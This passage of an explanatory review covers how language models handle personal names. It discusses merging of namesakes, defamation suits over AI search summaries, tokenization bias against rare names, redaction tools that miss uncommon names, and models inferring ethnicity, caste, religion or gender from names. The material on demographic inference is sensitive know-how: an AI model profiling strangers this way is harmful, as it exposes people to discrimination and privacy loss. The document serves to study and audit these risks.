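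All five models are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the models made these mistakes even though they had been given the correct documents, so adding web search to a chatbot doesn't by itself prevent it from merging people who share a name.

The safest response to an ambiguous name is to abstain or ask which person the user means. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent checked whether software had matched names to the right English equivalents. It mostly declined to judge names that several people or places shared. Most of its few disagreements with the reference answers involved namesakes, such as two villages with the same name, where it should also have declined.

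Some models abstain more readily than others. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) asked Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet whether each of 372 pairs of author records in transport research belonged to one person. The records in each pair shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Sonnet judged 154 pairs to be one person and Haiku only 42. The two models gave the same answer, which could be "unsure", for 42% of the pairs. Both were confident that Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim were one person, although the given names are plainly different. The shared co-authors misled them, because that context fit both people and so couldn't separate them.

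### Common East Asian names

Holding citation counts constant, Li found that models recognised computer scientists with common East Asian surnames 22.6% of the time and those with uniquely spelled names 44.6% of the time. The common-surname group consisted of people with two-character names, such as Liu Yang, and people whose given name appeared only as an initial.

Romanisation creates many of these shared names. Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, records the sound of a character, and many characters sound alike. The names 刘洋, 刘阳 and 刘扬 are different in Chinese, but all three become Liu Yang. Tone marks would distinguish some other names, but English text usually leaves them out. Initials add more ambiguity, since "Y. Liu" in a citation could also be Liu Yan or Liu Ying. When Li and Shi tested the names of medallists from a Chinese informatics contest, they put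 the Chinese characters next to the romanised names to reduce this ambiguity.

We can't attribute the whole gap of 22 percentage points to shared names. The comparison is between common East Asian names and unique names of any origin, so the groups differ in more than how common their names are. Researchers with Chinese names are more likely to work in China, where Li and Shi found much lower recognition of computer science faculty, though from a tiny sample. Peng and colleagues showed that American reporters also name researchers with Chinese names less often. Li acknowledges that other differences may remain after adjusting for citations.

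The scoring may add to the gap. Li's question began with "In computer science", which separates a computer scientist from a chemist but can't separate two computer scientists called Liu Yang. A model that accurately described the wrong Liu Yang would get no credit. But before the test, Li tried to remove names that several computer scientists shared, so the people with the most ambiguous names may be missing from the results. That would make the gap look smaller than it is.

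The citation counts were unreliable too. Li audited 20 highly cited researchers in computer systems whom models rarely recognised. OpenAlex, the database that supplied the counts, credited Yan Jiao with about 46,000 citations and Xinming Wang with about 45,000, but models recognised them only 6% and 1% of the time. The database had given them the citations of namesakes in other fields. Li's paper is inconsistent about whether this group contained two or three such errors. For 16 other names, Li could find no computer scientist, because the database entries belonged to people such as a virologist and a radiologist. "I don't know" was the right answer to those questions, and Li replaced them.

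These errors also weaken the adjustment for citations. A database that merges namesakes gives people with common names too many citations, so the adjustment compares them with more prominent researchers. That would exaggerate the disadvantage of having a common name, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Li uses Eric Mitchell as an example of someone whom models recognise less often because of his name. Mitchell helped lead the work on direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used way of training a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. He has about 15,000 citations, but models recognised him only 57% of the time. Li points out that a film director and various other professionals who share his name dominate its search results.

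The explanation is plausible, but the case of his co-author Rafael Rafailov casts some doubt on it. Rafailov also created DPO and has a much rarer name, yet he scored only 0.61 in Li and Shi's test, while DPO itself scored 0.92. The two tests used different questions and models, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a large part of Mitchell's problem may be that people write about DPO without naming its creators. Models also recognised the database researcher Dan Suciu only 18% of the time, despite his rare name and about 24,000 citations.

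### German footballers

Comparing people of the same nationality and profession avoids many of these difficulties. *Who's in the weights?* compared German footballers whose full names were unique in Wikidata with German footballers who shared their exact names with several other notable people. It matched the two groups on fame and found that a shared name lowered recognition slightly.

This is better evidence that sharing a name matters in itself, and it suggests that the effect is smaller than Li's figures imply. But the test also put people with shared names at less of a disadvantage, because In the Weights lets a model list a footballer alongside his namesakes, while a chatbot writing a single biography has to pick one person. The site also records a model's confidence, which can be high even when a biography mixes two people.

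### Merged identities and invented ones

A false statement about one person may be true of another, or it may have no source at all. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents that compare products or handle customer service. In that paper, a cross-entity misattribution is a claim that the agent's evidence supports for a different item from the one the agent chose. A pure hallucination is a claim that has no source in the evidence or the user's request and contradicts nothing known about the chosen item.

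With the Qwen3-32B model, 54.1% of runs on telecom tasks contained a claim about one item that the agent had taken from another. Such errors appeared in 17.1% of the runs in which the agent completed the task correctly, so an agent could pick the right item and still describe it incorrectly. The researchers built a system that checked risky claims against evidence about the chosen item alone, and corrected or deleted those that failed. On shopping tasks, this cut the share of runs with an error from 51.4% to 6.2%, while keeping about 81% of the claims. These tasks didn't involve people who share a name, but the same check would have caught the Dick Hanley error.

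The distinction is harder to apply to what a model states from memory, because no list of documents shows where a claim came from. Common names make it harder still, because if a model invents an engineer in Shanghai named Wei Zhang, a real one probably exists. Li and Shi found confidently worded but entirely fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names. Some were so close in topic to the reference texts that a program comparing only general meaning would have given them credit.

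### When someone else's crime is attached to a name

Jeffery Battle, an American veteran who does business as the Aerospace Professor, sued Microsoft in 2023 over a summary in its search engine, Bing. The summary combined his biography with the criminal record of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Microsoft argued that its user agreement required arbitration, and in October 2024 a federal court in Maryland agreed. Arbitration is private, so the case is unlikely to produce a public ruling on who is responsible when a summary merges two people's identities.

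In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of a similar error. It confronted him with one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, the summary falsely stated that he had been convicted of offences including sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. Press reports at the time traced the convictions to another man from Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If those reports are right, a shared surname and region were enough to cause the merge.

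The First Nation apologised publicly. Google said it uses such mistakes to improve its systems. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing that it was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the summary, as the Irish Examiner reported in *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. He has since dropped the case, with a notice of discontinuance dated July 29, 2026, according to Powless (2026) in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

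A third case shows that software can confuse people who don't share a name. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving life without parole, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. One summary cited a Wikipedia article that, according to the complaint, did not say this. Another, in June 2026, placed him in Butner, North Carolina.

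The sentence and the prison match those of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom the FBI had sent Keene to befriend in prison. Nearly everything written about the case mentions both men, so the summaries probably attributed Hall's sentence to Keene. A judge let part of Keene's lawsuit proceed in September 2026. On October 14, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the false statements had continued into late September. As of October 15, Google had not answered it. No court has decided whether his allegations are true.

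## How models handle rare names

People with rare names have fewer namesakes to be confused with, but a model has less text to learn those names from. For a model, a name is rare if it seldom appears in training text, so "Hillary" isn't rare even though few people have that name.

### From a name to tokens

Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training it. GPT-2's method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until it has about 50,000 tokens. A frequent name usually ends up as one token, while a rare name stays split into several.

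Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of a tokenizer that keeps "Emily" whole but splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The model then looks up a stored list of numbers for each token. Training on passages about Emilys adjusted the list for "Emily". The lists for "Emi" and "lee" also reflect other words that contain those pieces, so the model has to combine them into a name in its early layers, with few examples of "Emilee" to learn from.

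Suppose a model's training text has 100,000 passages about Emilys, who include nurses, poets and defendants, and only 40 about Emilees, 30 of which are results from one swimming club. The model has to use the rest of the sentence to predict what follows "Emily", but swimming is often the right guess after "Emilee". If the model leans towards swimming even when the sentence is about something else, it has overfitted: it has learned the peculiarities of a few examples instead of a pattern that holds for new ones.

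### Rare names in the models of 2021

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) looked for this kind of overfitting in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They took 3,757 first names from Tzioumis's mortgage list, labeled each with the ethnic group and gender most common among people with that name, and counted how often each name appeared in copies or approximations of the models' training text.

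White men's names had the highest median count in all four text collections. In the copy of GPT-2's training web pages, the median was 13,593 for White men's names, 2,142 for White women's, 1,034 for Black women's and 679 for Hispanic women's. The figures for Black names are uncertain because they come from only 37 women's names and 32 men's. Black people are underrepresented among mortgage applicants, so Wolfe and Caliskan probably missed some distinctively Black names or labelled them White.

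The more often a name appeared, the more likely it was to have its own token, with rank correlations from 0.630 in T5 to 0.835 in BERT. BERT had single tokens for 62% of the White men's names, 31% of the White women's and 8% of the Black women's. Wolfe and Caliskan write that White men's names were the most likely to have single tokens in every model, but their table shows a slightly higher share for Black women's names in GPT-2 (54.1% against 53.5%). The 54.1% figure may be a misprint, since the share for Black women's names was below 17% in the other three models.

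To measure how much a name's representation depends on context, they collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor" and substituted each of the other names in turn. "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week", for example. They then compared the numbers a model produced for the same name in different sentences. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If w_i is the name's representation in sentence i, and there are n sentences, then

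> self-similarity = (sum of cos(w_i, w_j) over all i ≠ j) / (n² − n)

A name with a self-similarity of 1 has the same representation in every sentence. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in every layer tested. The correlation between self-similarity and name frequency ranged from −0.523 to −0.763 and was strongest in XLNet's first layer.

A name could also score high because the model had learned so little about it that its initial representation barely changed. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore compared each name's later representations with its initial one. The more frequent a name was, the closer its later representations generally stayed to the initial one, with a correlation of up to 0.702 in BERT. The models changed the representations of rare names more, but produced much the same representation in every sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as overfitting to the few contexts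 in which those names appeared in training.

That is plausible, but they didn't check what those contexts were. Splitting a name may also raise its self-similarity directly. The "lee" in "Emilee" always follows "Emi", so part of its context is the same in every sentence.

Their measure of racial bias was whether a name's representation was closer to those of pleasant words or unpleasant ones:

> association = (average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all these cosines

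Among minority names in BERT, this score had a correlation of 0.492 with frequency when measured with the longer of two word lists, so rarer names tended to be closer to the unpleasant words. The correlation in BERT was −0.021 with the shorter list, and with the longer list it was −0.011 in GPT-2, 0.020 in T5 and −0.139 in XLNet. The 0.492 correlation is therefore weak evidence that rarity makes language models in general associate names with unpleasantness.

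More exposure didn't always reduce bias. In BERT, more frequent women's names tended to be more strongly associated with family relative to career (a correlation of −0.553). More varied text about people with rare names may help if rarity causes a bias, but more text of the same kind could make the bias worse if it comes from what people write about a group.

### Separating token length from race and gender

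Names that models split into several tokens tend to be rarer, and they also tend to belong to women and minorities, so a simple comparison can't show which of these matters. An and Rudinger tried to separate these factors. They started with names that appeared at least 200 times in the southern voter records, had more than half their bearers in one ethnic group, and had a gender listed in Social Security data. They chose up to 30 of these 5,748 names for each combination of four ethnic groups, two genders and three lengths (one, two or three BERT tokens), for a total of 686. This let them compare, for example, one-token and three-token names of Black women.

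The test used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the person's name shouldn't affect the answer. An and Rudinger generated about 4.8 million versions with new wrong answers and recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. When the person was called Nichelle, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or about 3.4%. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of the mistakes it led to.

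They then checked whether a simple rule could use these profiles to predict which of two sets a name came from. Accuracy would be about 50% if the model treated both sets alike, but for most pairs of sets it was close to 100%. The rule perfectly separated Black women's names from White women's names when all of them had one token, so race mattered even with gender and token length held constant. Token length mattered too, since the model made different mistakes with Black women's names of one token than with those of three. However, the rule couldn't distinguish Asian men's names from Asian women's names when all of them had one token. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

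High accuracy shows that a difference is consistent, but not that it is large or harmful. An and Rudinger also didn't hold the number of mentions constant, so how often the names appeared in training text may explain some of the apparent effect of token length.

They tried to remove the differences by training BERT on 16 times as many questions, with names spread evenly across the groups and token lengths. The names remained easy to separate, which suggests that most of the bias came from the original training. Shwartz and colleagues had more success when they changed the final training task, but they measured it only by counting changed answers, which is less sensitive than using a profile of 736 words.

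### Retests on newer models

The finding about whose names get a single token has held up well. Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida voter records, through the tokenizers of 12 models, including GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They found that 23,095 names (4.6%) were a single token in at least one of them. Among 7,469 common names with a clear link to one group, the share was 64.8% for White men's names and 12.1% for Black women's names.

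The number of tokenized names ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya. The DeepSeek figure may be too low because of a fault in the test, which found no DeepSeek tokens for capitalised names with a space before them but found thousands for every other tokenizer.

After adjusting for frequency, measured as the number of bearers, and length in letters, Black names had 0.42 times the odds of White names of being a single token, and Asian names had 1.55 times the odds of White names. Men's names had 3.36 times the odds of women's. The adjustment doesn't account for how often people write about the bearers.

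Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether a model describes someone differently when their name is a single token. They matched 200 one-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same ethnic group and gender, of similar length and with similar numbers of bearers. Each prompt gave a name and a short record, such as a fellowship applicant's, then an unfinished sentence about the person that began "In one adjective," and stopped at "seems". The researchers read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" at a middle layer and weighted them by favourability, from −5 to 5.

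On 100 pairs held back for the final test, one-token names scored 0.131 higher for fellowships than split names, averaged over three models. Nearly all of this gap came from Qwen3-4B, where it was 0.366, compared with 0.026 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.001 in Ministral 3B, so the effect depends heavily on the model. By the models' final output, the average fellowship gap had shrunk and a similar gap for job applicants had changed sign, so a gap in a middle layer is a poor guide to what a user would see. The researchers don't claim that splitting a name causes the gap, because they couldn't measure how often each name appeared in training text.

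Other recent results are mixed. Bhetwal and colleagues found that token length had no visible effect on which of two names small open models chose. But all their names came from lists of the 500 most popular for a given decade and gender, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare ones. In *Characterizing Bias*, most of the 11 models tested preferred Taiwanese names to mainland Chinese ones when choosing an employee. The researchers attribute this partly to particular characters and partly to differences in how tokenizers split the two scripts.

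No comparable retest of the self-similarity and pleasantness results seems to exist for the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Names in other scripts

A name that is familiar in Latin letters can be rare in another script. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this with 601 people with two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. They asked models whether both names belonged to the same person, writing the names either in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Tokenizers split the Devanagari names into about three times as many pieces as the Latin ones.

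When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs written in Latin letters and 8.5% of those written in Devanagari. It almost never matched two different people. In Malayalam, which uses a different script and belongs to another language family, it recognised 5.3% of the matching pairs.

Automatically converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters cut their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but didn't reliably improve accuracy. The conversion produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of the names. With the usual spelling, the model did as well as it had on the original Latin names, so familiarity with the spelling seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

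Qwen failed largely because it had a strong tendency to answer "no". When Gopal and colleagues added a constant to its score for "yes", its average accuracy on matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model evidently had useful information about many of the pairs it got wrong. Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, accepted most pairs, including those of different people.

Models also differ in how fully their vocabularies cover a script. *Camellia* (2025), a benchmark of cultural bias in Asian languages, reports that Qwen did better than Llama in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while Llama did better in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. In each case, the better model's vocabulary covered the script more fully.

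### Names that redaction tools miss

Hospitals, courts and companies use software to remove names from documents before sharing them, but the software can remove only the names it detects. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested name detection with about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into two-sentence texts that could be about a person or a thing. One began "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site". Adomite is a real surname that looks like the mineral adamite. For comparison, they also tested 200 of the most popular American first names.

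| Model | Popular names detected | Ambiguous names detected | Mineral-like names detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 82% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 78% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 62% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 57% | 10% |

People also found the texts hard. In a survey, 204 volunteers identified 66% of a selection of ambiguous names that models often missed, and 97% of the popular names.

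The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because every rare name in it also looks like something other than a person's name. Among the ambiguous names that resembled organizations or bacteria, those with more Google results were easier to detect. For the other types, many models' detection rates rose with frequency, then fell among the most frequent names. A hint about unusual names and one worked example raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate from 71% to 94%, so the model could identify many of the names it had missed.

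Pham and colleagues also tested the prompts of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude without identifying them. The summaries leaked 3.9% of the ambiguous names, but 18.2% when the user's text included a request to keep the name intact. Popular names leaked about 7.6% of the time with or without the request, so they were safer than ambiguous names only when the text included it. They leaked mostly because some, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places.

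In its model card for Privacy Filter, a small redaction model released in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) lists "under-detection of uncommon personal names" and regional naming conventions among the model's known failures. OpenAI also warns that performance may drop on non-Latin scripts.

Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested redaction on 1,067 real American police narratives. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing names or other indications of race, and the researchers had built a tool called bc2 to redact them. The next table shows the share of narratives in which each tool missed at least one name.

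| Tool | Narratives with a missed name |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, revised version | 2.1% |

This is a strict measure, since one missed name in a long narrative counts as a failure. Privacy Filter targets only private individuals, so some of its misses may be the names of police officers or others it isn't meant to redact. The 2.1% for bc2 is probably a little optimistic, because Walia and colleagues revised its prompts after studying its errors on the same narratives. Still, bc2 runs on GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5.4, so careful instructions for a particular kind of document may matter more than a newer model. The researchers didn't compare common names with rare ones, so these figures don't show whether people with rare names were more exposed.

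## What models infer about a stranger from a name

Most people are mentioned too rarely for a model to know anything specific about them, but it can still guess a stranger's gender, ethnicity or nationality from the name. Researchers made such guesses with census tables long before language models existed, and the standard US method is a useful benchmark for the models.

### Combining surname and address

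The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of a surname's bearers who belong to each group, then adjusts those shares for the ethnic make-up of the area where the person lives. If s is the surname, a the area and g a group, then

> P(g | s, a) is proportional to P(g | s) × P(g | a) / P(g)

Here P(g | a) is the group's share of the area's population and P(g) is its share of the national population. Take the surname Jackson, 53% of whose bearers are Black, and suppose that Black people make up 12% of the country but only 2% of a particular area. The two sides of the comparison are

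> Black: 0.53 × 0.02 / 0.12 = 0.088
>
> everyone else: 0.47 × 0.98 / 0.88 = 0.523

The probability that a Jackson from this area is Black is therefore 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.523), or about 14%. In an area that is 60% Black, the same calculation gives 93%.

Researchers often label each person with the most probable group, which discards a lot of information. Out of 1,000 Jacksons living in areas that are 2% Black, about 144 should be Black, but this method would label none of them Black. Adding up the probabilities would give the right total, though it wouldn't identify which people are Black.

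The formula also assumes that people of the same group have the same mix of surnames wherever they live. Greengard and Gelman showed in 2025 that this is false and that the resulting errors bias estimates for minorities.

### Language models against BISG

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that several language models now do better than BISG. The main test used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, who had all stated their race when they registered. Each prompt gave a name and a county and asked the model to choose a category. The table shows the percentage of each group in Florida that each method labelled correctly.

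| Group | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 88.5% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Black | 81.7% | 72.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 61.6% | 51.2% | 48.5% |
| All | 83.8% | 78.5% | 70.5% | 68.2% |

In North Carolina, Gemini scored 83.5% and BISG 68.9%. Not every model outperformed BISG. GLM-4.7-Flash, the smallest of the three open models tested, scored 62.3% in Florida.

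Much of Gemini's lead over BISG came from the first name, which basic BISG doesn't use. When Gemini had only the surname and county, its accuracy in Florida fell to 76.0%, which halved its lead. The county hardly mattered, since Gemini scored 82.8% from the full name alone.

The test also put BISG at a disadvantage in other ways. Dasanaike gave it county populations, although it can use much smaller areas, and didn't run the versions that include first names. BISG also relies on each county's actual population mix, which suits a typical voter but not a sample with four equal groups. On a random sample of 1,000 local elected officials, about 65% of whom were White, Gemini scored 90.4% and BISG 84.5%. The paper's abstract compares a best score of 84.7% with BISG's 68.2%, but the higher figure comes from tests on only 300 people, and BISG scored 79.8% in one of those.

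The models could have seen some of the voter records in training. North Carolina publishes its file online, but Florida supplies its own only on request. Gemini did about equally well in both states, so it probably wasn't repeating the records from memory.

BISG is especially inaccurate for Black people in prosperous areas, as the Jackson example suggests. In North Carolina, it mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and more than 65% in the richest. Its error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points with each additional $10,000 of median neighbourhood income. For Gemini, the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

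### Names outside the United States

BISG needs official tables that link surnames to groups, and few countries have them. A language model needs only a list of categories, so Dasanaike could also test models on religious sect in Lebanon and caste in India.

The Lebanese test used the names, in Arabic script, of 500 voters from each of seven sects, so random guessing would be right 14% of the time. Gemini scored 64.3% overall. It identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose surnames are distinctive, but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, possibly because they share naming customs with other Christians.

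Gemini correctly identified the caste category of 129 of 130 Indian members of parliament who hold seats reserved for either the Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities) or the Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities). The model may have known these public figures as individuals, so land records are a better test of inference. Gemini was right about 74.0% of 300 landowners from the state of Bihar, divided equally among four caste categories. It identified 97.3% of those from the Scheduled Castes, who often have surnames that indicate their caste, and 58.7% of those from the Scheduled Tribes. Its overall accuracy fell to 57.0% for village heads in Rajasthan, whose names have fewer such markers.

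Dasanaike also used models to label samples from the electoral rolls of six countries and compared the totals with each census. Gemini labelled 80.2% of voters in India as Hindu, against 79.8% in the census. In Uganda, it labelled 24.7% as Baganda, the largest ethnic group, against 16.5% in the census. In Costa Rica, it labelled 0.2% as Indigenous, against 2.4%. Accurate totals are weak evidence that the individual labels are accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Armenia, labelling everybody Armenian would give a total within two percentage points of the census.

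### Gender and age

Gender is much easier to infer than ethnicity. AlNuaimi and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, and each correctly inferred the gender of 96% to 99% of Florida voters. Error rates still varied by ethnicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong for roughly 1% of White voters and 5% of Asian voters, and Mistral Large was wrong for roughly 2% and 13%.

The same models were very bad at guessing age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but its guesses at a voter's birth year were off by 15.0 years on average, only slightly better than the 16.2 years from guessing 1970 for everyone. The models usually guessed that people were younger than they were, often by more than a decade. Birth records show that first names go in and out of fashion, but these models seem to have made little use of that.

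### Inferences that nobody asked for

All these tests asked the model to guess. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested whether a model infers a user's gender and race without being asked. They used linear probes on four open models, the largest being Magistral, with 24 billion parameters.

A linear probe is a simple classifier like those that Allen-Zhu and Li used to read facts from their models' internal numbers. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

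> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b

Here h₁ to hₖ are the model's internal numbers at one layer. The researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust the weights w and the constant b until, for example, women get positive scores and men get negative ones.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on 2,500 prompts in which an imaginary user stated their gender, race and class. One prompt began "Hi there, I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." Mentioning the neighbour forced the probe to distinguish the user from other people in the text. They then ran the same probes on prompts in which the user gave only a name. The probe for Magistral scored a typically female first name higher than a typically male one 98.9% of the time. For surnames typical of Black and of White Americans in the census, the figure was 98.4%.

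The training prompts stated each attribute outright, so this result suggests that "I'm a woman" and a name like Mary have similar effects on the model's internal numbers. Occupations had such effects too. In Qwen3 14B, the probe's gender scores for jobs had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the percentage of women in those jobs.

The result is less informative about ambiguous names. The surnames came from the two ends of the scale, so the result can't show how a model represents a Jackson, who is about equally likely to be Black or not. It also can't show how a model represents a Zhang, because the probe had only two racial categories.

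A successful probe shows that information is present, but the rest of the network may never use it. To test for use, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the answers change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this by adding or subtracting the direction their probe had found for race. As they increased the change, the model's guess at where the user's parents came from moved from Nigeria to France, or the reverse. The model can therefore use this information when a question concerns origin. But the researchers chose the size of the change, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary name affects an answer about something else. Measuring that requires a name-swap test.

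### Guessing nationality from famous namesakes

What a model knows about individuals can also help it guess about strangers. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* tested a method from January 2026 that works this way. Given a name, GPT-4.1-mini lists up to four politicians, scientists or other notable people with the same or a similar name. In response to a separate prompt, it lists up to four athletes and entertainers. The system then guesses the most common nationality across the two lists combined. If the model lists no one, as happened with about 18% of names, the system asks it for the nationality directly.

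With 99 nationalities to choose from, the method correctly classified 81.7% of 7,534 names. The best method that asked directly for the nationality scored 77.6%. In a separate comparison, removing the recall step cut accuracy from 81.4% to 75.0%, but removing either one of the two lists lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points.

The method goes wrong when the famous people come from a different country than the stranger. It labelled an Algerian named Riad Hammadou as French and a Ghanaian named Mohammed Muftawu as German. This probably happens more often to people from countries whose celebrities get little coverage in the training text.

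Some of the gain may come from the model recognising people instead of inferring nationality from their names. The names are from the same Wikipedia dataset that AlNuaimi and colleagues used, and the prompt asks for people with the exact name as well as similar ones. The method correctly labelled Santokh Singh Matharu as Kenyan, where direct prompting gave Indian. Nothing in that name suggests Kenya, so the model may well have recalled the person in the test. The method also corrected Natalie Cook from American to Australian, perhaps because the model recalled the Australian Natalie Cook who won an Olympic gold medal in beach volleyball. A fairer test would use people without Wikipedia articles.

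### An audit of ordinary people's names

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) studied what models associate with people who aren't famous. They first tried their method on eight models, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They then let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o associated with their own names.

The method works by completing sentences. To find out where Harry Potter lives, the system sends the model a fragment such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and tells it to correct the last word. It uses the first two letters of the true answer and 20 random pairs of letters, and repeats each with up to five wordings. An answer that keeps coming up ranks high. For GPT-4o, the ranking formula is

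> score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) / c_max + 0.05 × p(v)

where c(v) is the number of prompts that led to answer v, c_max is the count for the most frequent answer, and p(v) is the average probability the model gave to v, minus its probability when the sentence is about an unnamed "Person". The system also reports a confidence level, which is high when one answer dominates.

Confidence was generally higher for famous people than for invented ones, but it predicted accuracy poorly. For instance, many models repeatedly completed sentences about people's handedness with "ambidextrous". On the famous people, scores that combine precision with coverage of the true answers averaged 0.54 for Grok-3, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.16 for Ministral 8B.

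In the main study, each participant chose three of 50 attributes to check and then marked GPT-4o's answers as right or wrong. Its top answer was right 45% of the time. The next table lists the 11 attributes on which it reached 60%, followed by five on which it did badly.

| Attribute | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
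| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The headline figure of 11 attributes includes some weak cases. Only three people checked their awards, and the correct answer for "number of people killed" was presumably zero for nearly everyone. Most of the other attributes have few possible values or are easy to guess from a name.

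The participants regarded only 4% of the answers as violations of privacy, although 72% of the participants wanted a way to make models erase or correct information about them. But few had looked up anything sensitive. In an earlier survey of 155 people, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern, yet fewer than 3% of the participants in the main study chose to check their phone number or a medical condition.

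### Memory, inference or the commonest answer

GPT-4o could have got these answers right by using memorized facts about the participant, inferring the answer from the name, or giving the most common answer. For famous people, memorization is the only plausible explanation of some results. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, and the chance of guessing a full date is less than one in 35,000. Revealing two digits of the date improves those odds, but not nearly enough to explain that precision.

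There is little sign of memorized information about the ordinary participants. Of the 30 who checked their occupation, 25 said the information was online, but GPT-4o got only two right, even with the first two letters as a hint. The method tends to cut off answers longer than one word, so it may have missed a few correct job titles. Answers about participants with rare names were also no more accurate than those about participants with common names (45.6% correct against 50.0%), although a rare name should make someone easier to identify.

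The evidence that models make inferences from the name is stronger. GPT-4o's accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for the rest.

Staufer and Morehouse think memory also plays a role, because accuracy was 60.8% for information that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for other information. But the information people most often reported as online included their gender and native language, which a model can usually guess from a name. A fairer comparison would look at one attribute at a time, for example by checking whether GPT-4o guessed birth dates more accurately for people who had posted theirs.

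They also checked whether GPT-4o was just giving the most common answer. If it were, it should do well on brown eyes, the most common colour worldwide, and badly on blue. Accuracy remained fairly high for less common traits, including blue eyes, and they conclude that simple guessing is unlikely to explain the results. They call the check exploratory because some of the answers came from a single participant, and they accept that cues in the names may have played a part. Blue eyes are much more common in Poland than worldwide, and Poland was one of the countries with the most participants, so a model that inferred Polish origin from a name could reasonably guess blue.

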